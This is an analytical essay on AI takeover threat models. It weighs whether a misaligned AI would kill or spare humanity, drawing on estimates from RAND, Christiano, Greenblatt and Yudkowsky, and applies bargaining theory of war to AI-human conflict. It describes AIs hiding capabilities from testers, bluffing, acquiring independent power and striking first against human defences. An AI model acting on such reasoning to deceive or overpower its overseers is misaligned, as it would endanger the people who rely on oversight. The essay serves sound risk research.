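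If competition for resources drives the AI, though, extinction is more likely than submission. Another commentator, Kate Vredenburgh, had suggested that people might survive with permanently low welfare. Cappelen and colleagues replied that if an AI had reason to push people down to bare subsistence to free up resources, it would have the same reason to push them below that level. An indifferent AI would keep people alive in misery only if they were useful to it.

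### How hard it would be to kill everyone

Killing every human is far harder than destroying civilisation. Vermeer led a three-person RAND team that studied whether an AI could cause human extinction if it tried, and he described the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. It concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

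Vermeer's team found that an AI would need four things:

- an objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people to support it.

The team thought the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing, but that someone could plausibly build an AI with all of them, perhaps without meaning to. Operating without people may be the hardest, because it requires the same independence in power, chips and repairs that an escaped AI would need to be safe from human engineers. The AI would still need that independence after society had started to collapse, because it would have to keep acting to reach the survivors.

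This weakens the claim that killing people is the easiest option. The last survivors would be the hardest to find and, without factories or power stations, the least able to build a rival AI. An AI concerned only with threats might destroy governments, armies and the chip industry, which could kill billions of people, but it would have little reason to hunt down a few thousand villagers on remote islands. The motive of removing threats therefore explains mass death better than it explains extinction.

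Environmental destruction could still kill the islanders, even without the first item on the list, an objective of causing extinction, if the AI's industry spread until no habitable land was left. Vermeer stresses that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. But the team asked whether a deliberate attempt could succeed, and it built its scenarios around three threats that people already worry about, so the finding doesn't rule out extinction as a side effect of much larger industrial growth.

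*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, calls the RAND report's main conclusion "vastly overconfident" because the report leaves out much of why leading thinkers believe AI could cause extinction. It also suggests that an AI could steal money and hire people to do any physical work it needed. The reply admits that all this is speculative and that calculation could do little to settle it. Hired workers would help only while there was still an economy where they could spend their pay. After that, the AI would need its own machines to kill the people who remained.

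## What sparing humanity would cost an AI, and who might survive

Even if an AI's industry were about to make the Earth uninhabitable, the AI could keep people alive if it had a reason to. Several researchers argue that this would take almost none of its resources, so a very weak reason might be enough. If they are right, extinction is far from certain even after a misaligned AI has taken over.

### Christiano's reply to Soares

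Nate Soares, now the president of MIRI, argued in his 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no concern for people would kill them for the resources they use. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that Soares should have asked how large the gain would be. Christiano guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion.

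Nearly all of this gain would come from saving time. An AI that built factories as fast as it could would wreck the climate, so it would have to slow down to keep the Earth habitable. Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. The price of a delay is the distant galaxies that slip out of range in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI loses one five-billionth of everything it could ever reach for each year it waits. Then:

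- a year's delay costs 1 / 5,000,000,000, or 0.2 billionths;
- a month's delay costs a twelfth of that, or about 0.017 billionths.

Christiano compared this with what people would pay for things they barely care about. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year for the whole species. He thought most societies would pay far more than that to help aliens, or to honour gods they were fairly sure didn't exist. He argued that when so few resources are at stake, even a tiny preference about whether people live or die would matter more to an AI than the resources it could gain.

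He still thought there was about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions of people, but he considered complete indifference a less likely cause than several others. AIs at war with each other might seize everything they could. A fairly weak AI might kill people because it had no safer way to beat them. Or an AI might want something specific that left no room for people, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre.

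Another commenter applied the same reasoning to surveillance, which Soares had argued could take more resources than killing. The commenter estimated that several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with a human body. If so, an AI with the resources of many stars could watch everyone indefinitely using a negligible share of them.

Soares answered that he had only meant to explain what a completely indifferent AI would do. He thought that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, was almost as hard as solving alignment altogether. But he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, though he didn't count replacing people with an improved imitation as sparing humanity. He also found it plausible that an AI would store records of people's brains and sell them to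 aliens.

He said he had not thought much about these possibilities because he cares mainly about what happens to the rest of the universe. One commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed, so anyone who tells them they almost certainly will be should have good grounds.

### Reasons an AI might have to spare people

Ryan Greenblatt put probabilities on the steps of this argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), though he warns that the notes are low-effort and the topic is very speculative. He accepts the argument from indifference, but he thinks an AI would probably have some reason to keep people alive, either because it cared about them a little or because someone else would reward it for sparing them.

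The concern could come from training on human writing and human judgements, which might give an AI some reluctance to override what existing people want. Greenblatt thinks this could happen even if developers put only as much effort into alignment as they needed to sell a product. He compares the situation to people meeting weaker aliens who wanted to go on living on their own planet, and he doubts that people would do anything as bad as killing them.

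Commenters on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that the argument generalised from a single species. One added that if AIs reliably acquired this kind of respect, alignment would be nearly solved, since developers would only have to strengthen it. That seems too strong, because an AI could care enough to spend a billionth of its resources on people and still take everything else, and nobody knows how to strengthen one of an AI's motives without changing the others.

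An AI spreading through space might eventually meet alien civilisations, and some of them might reward it for having kept humans alive. That prospect could give the AI a reason to spare people even if it didn't care about them.

The reward could also come from *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each act on what they expect the other to do. In an example from Christiano's reply, people somewhere out of reach have kept control of their AI. They can run simulations in which an AI wrongly believes it has defeated its makers, and give real resources to any simulated AI that treats the losers kindly. An AI that really has won can't be certain it isn't in one of these simulations. If it expects someone to be running them, it has a selfish reason to leave its own defeated humans alive.

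Let q be the AI's estimate of the chance that it is in such a simulation, R the reward for kindness, and c the cost of sparing people if the victory is real. A purely selfish AI would spare them if

qR > (1 − q)c.

With q at one in a million, R at 1% of a universe's resources and c at a billionth, the left side is ten times the right. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how even a far-fetched reason to spare people could change an AI's decision when doing so takes so few resources.

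Far-fetched reasons could also lead an AI not to spare humanity. One commenter compared the argument to Pascal's wager with several gods who want different things. Some aliens might trade for a thriving human civilisation, but others might prefer a perfectly preserved frozen copy, or a zoo. An AI would also have to choose before it knew which buyers existed. Greenblatt answered that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people would consider as bad as death. He guessed that about 60% of his optimism came from trade and about 40% from the AI's own concern for humans. Soares said that one of the main theories behind acausal cooperation had looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he examined it closely.

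### How a small motive could fail

An AI might care slightly about people and still let them die because it was impatient. An AI with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 values a gain next year at 90% of the same gain now. If it waited a month, it would lose about 0.9% of the value it hoped to gain, which is nearly nine million times as much as a billionth. A slight concern for people would not outweigh that loss. Greenblatt points out that such an AI would also be less dangerous in other ways, because it would put less value on a takeover whose benefits came slowly and would be more willing to accept a deal from people.

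Competition could make a patient AI behave as if it were impatient. If several AIs were racing to claim the solar system, a few days' lead could greatly change each one's share, even though it would hardly change the total they could eventually reach. Christiano thought this was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares disagreed because he expected a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, so any fight over resources would be short. The takeover Soares expected would be safer for humanity in one respect, since an AI with no rivals could wait without losing its share.

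An AI might also prefer to spare humanity but never act on that preference. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are bad at acting on very minor priorities unrelated to their main work, even when doing so would take very few resources. A company might prefer not to flood a rare beetle's habitat and still build the dam because nobody was responsible for protecting the beetle. Greenblatt thinks an AI managing a huge industrial expansion might do better, but he isn't sure.

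None of this covers deaths during the takeover. While people could still fight back, the AI might risk losing everything by sparing them, so a willingness to give up a billionth of its resources for their sake would have very little influence on its decision. An AI only slightly stronger than humanity might find a pandemic the surest way to win. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, and the more rogue AIs there were, the more likely it would be that at least one stood to gain from mass death.

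Greenblatt found some reassurance in human coups, which usually kill a small fraction of the population. Commenters replied that coup plotters want a country to rule and foreign customers to sell to, and that an AI might need neither. His better argument is that killing provokes resistance, so an AI that was steadily gaining power without violence could lose if it started a massacre. It might also want human allies for a while. When another commenter suggested that an AI could start a nuclear war to make taking over easier, Greenblatt guessed that this would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

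### Greenblatt's estimates

All of Greenblatt's figures apply only if a misaligned AI has already taken over, and they don't measure how likely that is. His definition of takeover excludes cases in which the AI gets its power by trading with people and largely keeps its side of the deals.

He begins with industrial growth. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough. So the chance that this motive protects people is 0.85 × 0.80, or roughly 70%. He raises it slightly because there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AI would care enough to give up over a thousandth of its resources, and because some AIs may not want rapid growth at all. That leaves a 25% chance that growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

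| Cause of death | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% |
| An active wish to kill or remake people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No figure given, but about 25% of people die on average if growth has not caused extinction | 5% if growth has not caused extinction, so about 4% overall |

The extinction figures add up to 23%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which adds about 26% (0.75 × 0.35). The total is 51%, so he concludes that a takeover would kill about half of all living people on average. This average covers very different outcomes, and it would be the same if half of all takeovers killed everyone and the other half killed nobody.

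Each of these numbers is one person's guess, and his guesses have changed. In a comment on Soares's 2023 post, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, with a two-thirds chance in those cases that it would kill everyone, which made extinction about 33% likely. He later cut the 50% to about 20%. After publishing the 2025 notes, he raised the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%.

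The result depends heavily on the 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to spare people. A reader of the Redwood version, who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions, put that chance at no more than 10 to 15%. The reader gave only 1% to concern left over from training, because alignment work good enough to produce real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover. Using 12.5%, the midpoint of the reader's range, and the same 20% chance of failure, the chance that people are protected falls from about 70% to 10%.

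### What survival would mean

Greenblatt's survivors might not live on anything like the present Earth. An AI with a very small motive to spare humans could build up its industry at full speed, pause to move everyone into shelters, and then let the oceans boil. He thinks this would take less than a year and probably less than a month. Leaving the Earth intact would take somewhat longer, though he still expects it to use less than a billionth of the AI's resources.

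*Uploading*, or scanning a person's brain and running it as software, might take closer to a trillionth. Greenblatt counts uploading someone against their will as death unless they would accept it on reflection. He also counts it as death if a person's brain is rewired to make them approve of the AI. Under this broad definition, he counts humanity as extinct only if the takeover leads to every human dying within 300 years.

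These definitions matter because some commenters think an AI would be more likely to store scans than to look after bodies, since it could keep a scan switched off and sell it to almost any buyer. Greenblatt replied that the main drawback for the AI in either case is the delay while it rounds people up, so uploading them would save it little. He agrees that a person whose scan is never run is dead. Another commenter suspected that many people, especially religious people, would fear being uploaded and traded to aliens more than death.

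Greenblatt accepts that humanity would be disempowered in all of these cases, so survivors would have no say in what happened next. His argument counts against the claim that extinction is certain, but someone who expects either extinction or submission could accept all of it. He also doesn't think moderate changes in the estimates should change what anyone does about AI.

### Whether slight concern means a slight share

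The most serious objection to Greenblatt's calculation is that a billionth of an AI's resources could still be enormous. If an AI could reach a billion galaxies, a billionth of them would be one galaxy, with perhaps a hundred billion stars. Even 0.017 billionths would be 1.7 billion stars, and an AI that cared slightly about people might well prefer having those stars to sparing humanity.

One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued that a slight preference normally leads to no spending at all. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her budget on apples, unless she wants variety or gets tired of peaches. On this view, Greenblatt has to explain why an AI would be different.

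The two sides describe different kinds of concern. Let c be the share of its resources that an AI loses by sparing people, and let N be the number of galaxies it can reach.

- If the AI values human survival as much as s galaxies, it spares people only when s > cN.
- If it is willing to spend a share f of whatever it has on people, it spares them when f > c.

In the first case, people become less safe as the universe gets bigger, because N grows and s does not. Greenblatt means the second, in which N doesn't matter. He accepts that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to spare people, but he thinks AIs, like people, may have other kinds of motive. He says even someone who mostly wants to do as much good as possible probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

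His critic thought this confused a human quirk with a general feature of minds, because people are notoriously insensitive to scale and a superintelligence with the same habit would be worse at many other things. That may be true if the habit affected all its reasoning. But refusing to kill for gain needn't be a mistake about scale, since a person who refuses to commit murder for a billion dollars usually understands how much money that is.

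A slight concern could also easily be about the wrong thing. If small motives matter, an AI might act on a small wish to make the Earth beautiful, or to fill it with grateful users. One commenter compared the result to a child who wants a pet and is content with a plush toy. An AI that valued something about people might be just as satisfied with a crude imitation of them. Greenblatt answers that an AI could pursue some other plan for the Earth and still keep people alive elsewhere using a very small share of its resources. This works only if the AI also wants the real people, and the question of how likely that is remains.

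### What Yudkowsky and Soares say about survival

In 2024, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wrote about what an AI would give up by sparing humanity. His essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, appears on MIRI's site and responds to critics who point to all the energy available beyond Earth.

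Yudkowsky calculates that an AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors would give up about 0.000000045% of the Sun's output by leaving a gap for the Earth. This is proportional to $77 out of the $170 billion that the businessman Bernard Arnault had at the time. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will. Even if he handed out his money at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about two billion gifts, and there are far more than two billion things he could spend it on.

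This is a good answer to the people it addresses, but it doesn't refute Christiano, who never claimed that AI would spare people just because doing so would take few resources. Yudkowsky himself says the analogy is narrow. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", and Yudkowsky argues that the outcome depends almost entirely on the wanting. He even suggests that keeping humanity alive could take less energy than leaving a gap in the collectors. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth, would keep everyone alive.

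Whether an AI would want people to live is still in dispute. The point about random gifts seems weak here, because people would not be a random item on an AI's list. They would have built it, and its training data would be mostly about them. That makes an AI more likely to have some attitude to people, though it might not be a kind one.

In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". They add that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting that a friend will die after seeing the friend lift a vial of poison. A doctor might invent a miracle cure that left the friend merely paralysed, but that possibility is no reason to drink the poison.

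The analogy supports a decision that Greenblatt would agree with, but it doesn't support the probability. Even someone who thinks half the people who drink the poison survive would tell a friend not to drink it.

### What surveys and personal estimates measure

The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several well-known researchers then gave their own estimates of the risk in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* reports that he was speaking for himself and considered the risk from current models low. International Business Times' *Five Leading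 AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said 10% within a decade didn't seem unreasonable, but that nobody knows how to estimate it.

Other estimates were higher but rested on different assumptions, so averaging the figures would be meaningless. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists an estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who gave no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments did not regulate AI and companies did not coordinate a slowdown.

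Some statements in the same weeks were about loss of control rather than extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His reply to Soares suggests that he was not predicting that everyone will die.

Two people who give the same probability of extinction can disagree widely about how likely humanity is to lose control. If extinction could come only through a misaligned takeover, and a takeover had a 25% chance of causing it, as Greenblatt estimates, then a 10% risk of extinction would require a 40% risk of takeover (0.10 / 0.25). Someone who thinks a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone can reach the same 10% with a takeover risk only slightly above 10%.

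The largest surveys don't separate extinction from permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues about the technology's long-term effects. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers were asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That paper also reports answers to an adapted version of the question from an audience at Harvard. The audience's mean answer was about 50%, but they had chosen to attend an event on AI risk.

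AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the probability of extinction or comparable disempowerment. About a quarter of respondents gave at least 25%. The median had doubled in a year, before any of the incidents of 2026.

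Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies. Researchers also seem less focused on the risk when nobody asks about it directly. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open question. The two results are compatible, because someone can give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about other things.

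Answers to the merged question give little more than an upper limit on respondents' estimates for extinction. A researcher who answers 10% with only misaligned takeovers in mind would put extinction at about 2.5% if she agrees with Greenblatt, and at nearly 10% if she agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares. Respondents may also be thinking of a gradual loss of power in which nobody dies.

Surveys that ask about extinction alone avoid this problem, but they are older or smaller. *Existential risk from AI survey results* notes that attendees at an earlier conference estimated only the chance of human extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100. It suggests that this narrower question might partly explain why their estimates were lower than those of people asked about existential risk in general. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania discusses a 2022 chart of expert estimates for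 extinction by 2100. The estimates range from 0.1% to 100% and are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about as many experts fell between 0.1% and 1% as between 10% and 100%.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks such claims aren't scientific because nobody can prove or disprove them. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes her alongside Soares, who says the most likely outcome is that everyone dies. Her objection applies equally to Greenblatt's 25%. Researchers can test some of the assumptions behind these numbers, such as whether training leaves AI systems with any lasting concern for people, but they can't observe how often a takeover ends in extinction.

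## When opposed aims lead to war

Greenblatt's estimates assume the AI has already won. If an AI were only about as powerful as humanity, both sides would first have to decide whether to fight. Opposed aims alone wouldn't make war certain. Governments often have disputes but rarely go to war over them, because even the winner loses lives and resources.

*Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), treats these losses as the central puzzle about war. If both sides know that a war will destroy things they value, both would gain by agreeing beforehand to roughly the outcome the war would produce. Fearon found two convincing explanations for why rational opponents might fight instead. They may have private information about their strength and reasons to lie about it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, which is called a *commitment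 problem*.

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein (2025) applies this theory to AI and argues that both problems would be unusually severe. He gives detailed reasons to doubt that people and an AI could settle their differences peacefully, though he doesn't claim that war is certain. These reasons bear directly on the third premise, that no agreement would hold.

### The bargaining range

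Fearon illustrates the puzzle with two people who have to divide $100. They can agree on a split or fight. Fighting costs each person $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole $100, so it is worth $30 to each (0.5 × $100 − $20). Both therefore do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

In the version Goldstein uses, two sides, A and B, dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, the war destroys a share d of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. Then:

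- fighting is worth p(1 − d) to A, so A accepts any share at least that large;
- fighting is worth (1 − p)(1 − d) to B, so B lets A have anything up to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

The shares between these two limits make up the *bargaining range*. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, it runs from 0.4 to 0.6. (Goldstein's text gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is the share B must keep, and A can get at most the rest.) The range is always d wide, because by staying at peace the two sides can divide what war would have destroyed.

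A bargaining range can therefore exist however much the two sides' aims conflict. If an AI wanted to cover the Earth with computers and people wanted to live on it, they could still divide the land. But this result depends partly on Fearon's assumption that neither side prefers a gamble to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average payoff. An AI might prefer the gamble. If its project needed all the world's electricity and was useless with half, it would rather take a 50% chance of everything than a guaranteed half.

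Fearon also assumes that the sides can divide whatever they are fighting over. That looks doubtful if the dispute is over who has the final say about the world's armies. He thought indivisible disputes were rare, because the sides can usually add payments, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. Powell (2006) argued that indivisible prizes aren't a separate cause of war, and that the obstacle is a commitment problem. For example, two sides can toss a coin for a throne, but the loser may refuse to give it up.

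### When both sides expect to win

The range of splits that both sides would accept can disappear if both are optimistic about winning. Suppose again that a war would destroy a fifth of the pot. A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, so it demands at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. B thinks A's chance is only 40%, so it expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from fighting and offers A at most 0.52. No split satisfies both, so they fight, even though at least one of them must be wrong about the odds.

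The more destructive a war would be, the more the two sides must disagree about their odds before no deal is possible. The bargaining range closes when A's estimate of its own chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of A's chance by more than d / (1 − d), where d is the share of everything at stake that the war would destroy. If d is 0.2, the gap must exceed 25 percentage points. If d is 0.5, the gap would have to exceed 100 points, which it can't, so disagreement about the odds could not rule out a deal. A war that wrecked power grids and chip factories would hurt an AI as well as people, so there might be room for an agreement even if both sides badly misjudged their chances.

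Goldstein gives many reasons to expect misjudgements. Nobody knows how to turn an AI's score on a test into its chance of winning a war. People and AI have never fought a war, so neither side has past experience to learn from. Much of the fighting might take place on computer networks, and chemical and biological weapons might not harm an AI. AI systems also behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training and make decisions far faster than people.

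He recognises that all this shows only that the outcome would be hard to predict. Two sides could both find it hard to predict and still arrive at the same odds. He therefore adds that AIs may analyse evidence very differently from people, and that people may assume AI will always be docile and treat their own victory as certain. Both sides might also bluff.

Fearon considers bluffing the most important of these, because he holds that fully rational opponents with the same information would agree about the odds. Suppose an AI could win by exploiting an undiscovered flaw in the software that runs power stations. It couldn't prove its strength without revealing the flaw, which engineers would then fix. A much weaker AI that knew of no such flaw could make the same threat, and people would have trouble telling the two apart.

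Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal theory, explain why diplomacy might not solve this. If each side is unsure only about how much the other minds fighting, a mediator can propose a split in proportion to their military strength, and both will accept. If they are unsure about each other's strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A strong side has to get more than a weak one, and every weak side will claim to be strong unless demanding more carries some risk of war.

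A developer can run the same AI model through thousands of simulated attacks, which no general can do with a foreign army. Goldstein may therefore exaggerate how much harder it is to assess an AI than a human adversary. But testing works only if the AI doesn't hide what it can do and people have a copy of the version they would be fighting.

### When one side is getting stronger

Two sides that agree on their odds of winning a war may still fight if those odds are about to change. In a hypothetical example, an AI would have a 30% chance of beating people in a war today and a 90% chance later. War destroys a fifth of what they are fighting over, the winner keeps the rest for good, and the future is worth three times as much as the present.

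- If people fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 4 = 2.24.
- If they keep the peace, the most they can get now is the whole pot, worth 1. Later the AI could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from fighting, so it would leave them no more than 0.28. In total they get at most 1 + 3 × 0.28 = 1.84.

People would do better to attack at once, which would make this a *preventive war*. Yet both sides would prefer a lasting deal. If people kept 60% of the pot permanently, they would get 2.4 and the AI 1.6, compared with 2.24 and 0.96 from fighting. But people couldn't trust the AI to settle for 40% once it could expect 72% from a war.

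Nobody in this example misunderstands anyone or wants a war for its own sake. People don't even have to fear that the AI will attack them later. Fearon stresses that a declining side fights because of the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger. In his own model, the rising side's chance of winning goes from p₁ to p₂ after one period and stays there. If δ is the discount factor and c is what a war costs the declining side, that side attacks when

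δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as δ approaches 1, so a side that cares a lot about the distant future will fight over a smaller shift in power.

Fearon's main historical example is 1914. German leaders accepted a serious risk of war partly because Russia's army was growing. Russia might have been glad to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks fear of a stronger Russia made Germany more willing to risk war, but he doesn't think it caused the war alone.

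The shift in power between people and AI could be much larger. Goldstein points out that AI systems improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, that some abilities appear suddenly, and that AI may increasingly improve itself. The sudden jumps worry him most, because two sides can keep adjusting their deal when power shifts gradually, but a jump may leave the weaker side no time to respond.

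Some obvious concessions would themselves shift power. People might offer to let an AI improve itself a little, or the AI might offer to keep an off-switch. Either would change who was likely to win the next dispute. Similarly, if wealth brings power, paying a rival to stay peaceful makes it more dangerous. Baliga and Sjöström call this problem Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders.

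Goldstein's conclusion that no obvious compromise over self-improvement is possible seems too strong. Baliga and Sjöström also describe how a series of small deals may avoid war if power grows smoothly with wealth and the rising side can keep short-term promises. People could similarly let an AI make one modest improvement to itself at a time and check the results before allowing another. This would fail if an improvement that looked modest turned out to be large.

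### Whether an AI could make binding promises

States face commitment problems because no higher authority can enforce their agreements. An AI might be able to bind itself in ways a government can't. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), a post about disputes between AI systems, suggests that an AI could train a commitment into itself and let others verify it with interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings. If an AI could prove to people that it would never use its later strength to reopen a deal, they would have no reason to attack it first.

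But people would have to be able to check the proof, and the post is about AIs checking each other. Firm commitments can also cause the conflicts they are meant to prevent, because an AI that could bind itself to keep a treaty could also bind itself to refuse anything less than most of the Earth. In one of the post's examples, one AI commits to demanding 50% of a resource and another commits to demanding 70%. They can no longer agree, even though neither is hiding anything or planning to cheat.

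### When it pays to strike first

A large first-strike advantage creates another commitment problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to do so.

Suppose each side's losses from fighting would equal 10% of the value of what they are disputing, and an AI would win 60% of the time if it struck first but only 35% of the time if people did. The AI would be tempted to attack unless people gave it more than 50% (60 − 10). People would be tempted to attack unless the AI accepted less than 45% (35 + 10). No division satisfies both conditions. These numbers are invented too, but similar ones could apply if an AI could disable people's defences before they noticed, and people could cut its power before it noticed.

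A *pre-emptive* war starts from fear of an imminent attack, whereas a *preventive* war starts from fear of a long-term shift in power. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. Even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly overestimated the benefits of attacking first, they didn't think that someone would attack whatever the diplomats agreed. He thinks such advantages mostly make other problems worse by narrowing the range of possible deals.

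### Keeping a war limited

If a war did start, it could stay limited, as when two sides fight over a border province but leave each other's capitals alone. Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a *stag hunt*, a game in which each side does best by cooperating, but only if the other does too. The table gives his payoffs for one side, and the other side's are the same.

| Own choice | Opponent fights a total war | Opponent fights a limited war |
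|---|---|---|
| Total war | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Limited war | 0 | 0.4 |

Both sides prefer a limited war, which gives each 0.4, to a total war, which gives each 0.1. But a side that holds back alone gets nothing. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that its opponent will too.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that opponents settle on limits in war with the help of *focal points*, options that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to pick them. For example, people who have to name the same positive number without talking to each other tend to choose 1. In war, coastlines, national borders and the line between conventional and nuclear weapons can serve as focal points. Schelling added that a limit works best if it applies to both sides, so that a country that spares its enemy's cities can hope for the same in return.

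Goldstein argues that many of these limits would be missing between people and AI. AIs may have no cities or territory of their own, and if any of them can join the fighting, none are civilians. Their data centres may stand in human cities, so people could hardly attack them without killing other people. Even tit for tat requires each side to be able to match what the other has done to it.

Fearon doubts that two opponents would get stuck in a stag hunt, since they could talk. An AI trained on human writing would know about the Geneva Conventions and could propose a limit as easily as a diplomat could. A more basic problem is that an AI has no civilians. Both sides gain from restraint in a stag hunt, but an AI with nothing comparable to lose might gain nothing by sparing human civilians. Better communication wouldn't help then, and people would have to offer it something else in return.

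### Goldstein's proposals

Goldstein's proposals mostly follow from his diagnosis. To reduce disagreement about who would win, he suggests better tests of AI's military abilities, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. To reduce power shifts, he suggests limiting how fast AI improves and restricting AI's role in building better AI.

A limit on AI's growth might not have to keep it weaker than people. In the preventive war example, if the AI would later give people the best deal it could accept without fighting, peace could be worth more to people than war as long as the AI's later chance of winning stayed below about 73%. If the AI drove the hardest possible bargain, that threshold would be about 48%. The AI might welcome a limit while it was still weak, because the limit would make people less likely to attack.

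He also wants to create focal points where none exist. Developers could keep military and civilian AIs clearly separate. Each human city could have a matching cluster of computers that people would destroy if the AIs attacked the city, an idea he adapts from the physicist Leo Szilard. People could even give AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, so that a war could be fought over a border and each side could offer to stay on its own side of it.

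Other proposals would make it harder for AIs to act together. Schelling observed that a man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob can't coordinate. Goldstein suggests building AIs with many different designs and giving each a national identity, so that it feels loyal to a human state. The attack on Hugging Face offers some support for varied designs, because a single family of models was behind most of it.

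These two sets of proposals seem hard to combine. An AI state in Antarctica would give AIs the shared government that Goldstein elsewhere hopes to prevent, and AIs loyal to existing states would have no territory to exchange for anyone else's. People would probably have to choose between keeping AIs divided and giving them a single representative who could negotiate for them. Keeping them divided looks safer while people are clearly stronger, but if war came anyway, there could be nobody able to make peace on the AIs' behalf.

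Goldstein also recommends more trade between people and AIs, supported by property and contract rights, because both sides would then have more to lose from a war. He suggests making AIs citizens of democracies or founding a democratic AI state, since democracies almost never fight each other. That pattern has been observed only among human states, and it is unclear how democracy would work if some voters could copy themselves.

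### Which AIs the model covers

The bargaining model still applies when one side is much stronger, but the weaker side gets less as the gap in strength grows. Suppose an AI had a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 1% of what was at stake. People could expect about 1% of the original total from fighting (0.01 × 0.99). The most they could keep in a deal would be about 2% (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), because the AI could expect the other 98% from fighting. The AI would in effect dictate terms, and people would accept them because fighting would be even worse.

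One or two per cent of the world's resources would still be far more than the billionth or less that Christiano thought it would take to keep everyone alive, so an AI might dictate terms that people could live under. But even this small share depends on people still being able to fight. As the AI's chance of winning approaches 100% and its expected losses approach zero, the share that people can demand also approaches zero. Their fate would then depend on what the AI wanted, as in Greenblatt's scenarios.

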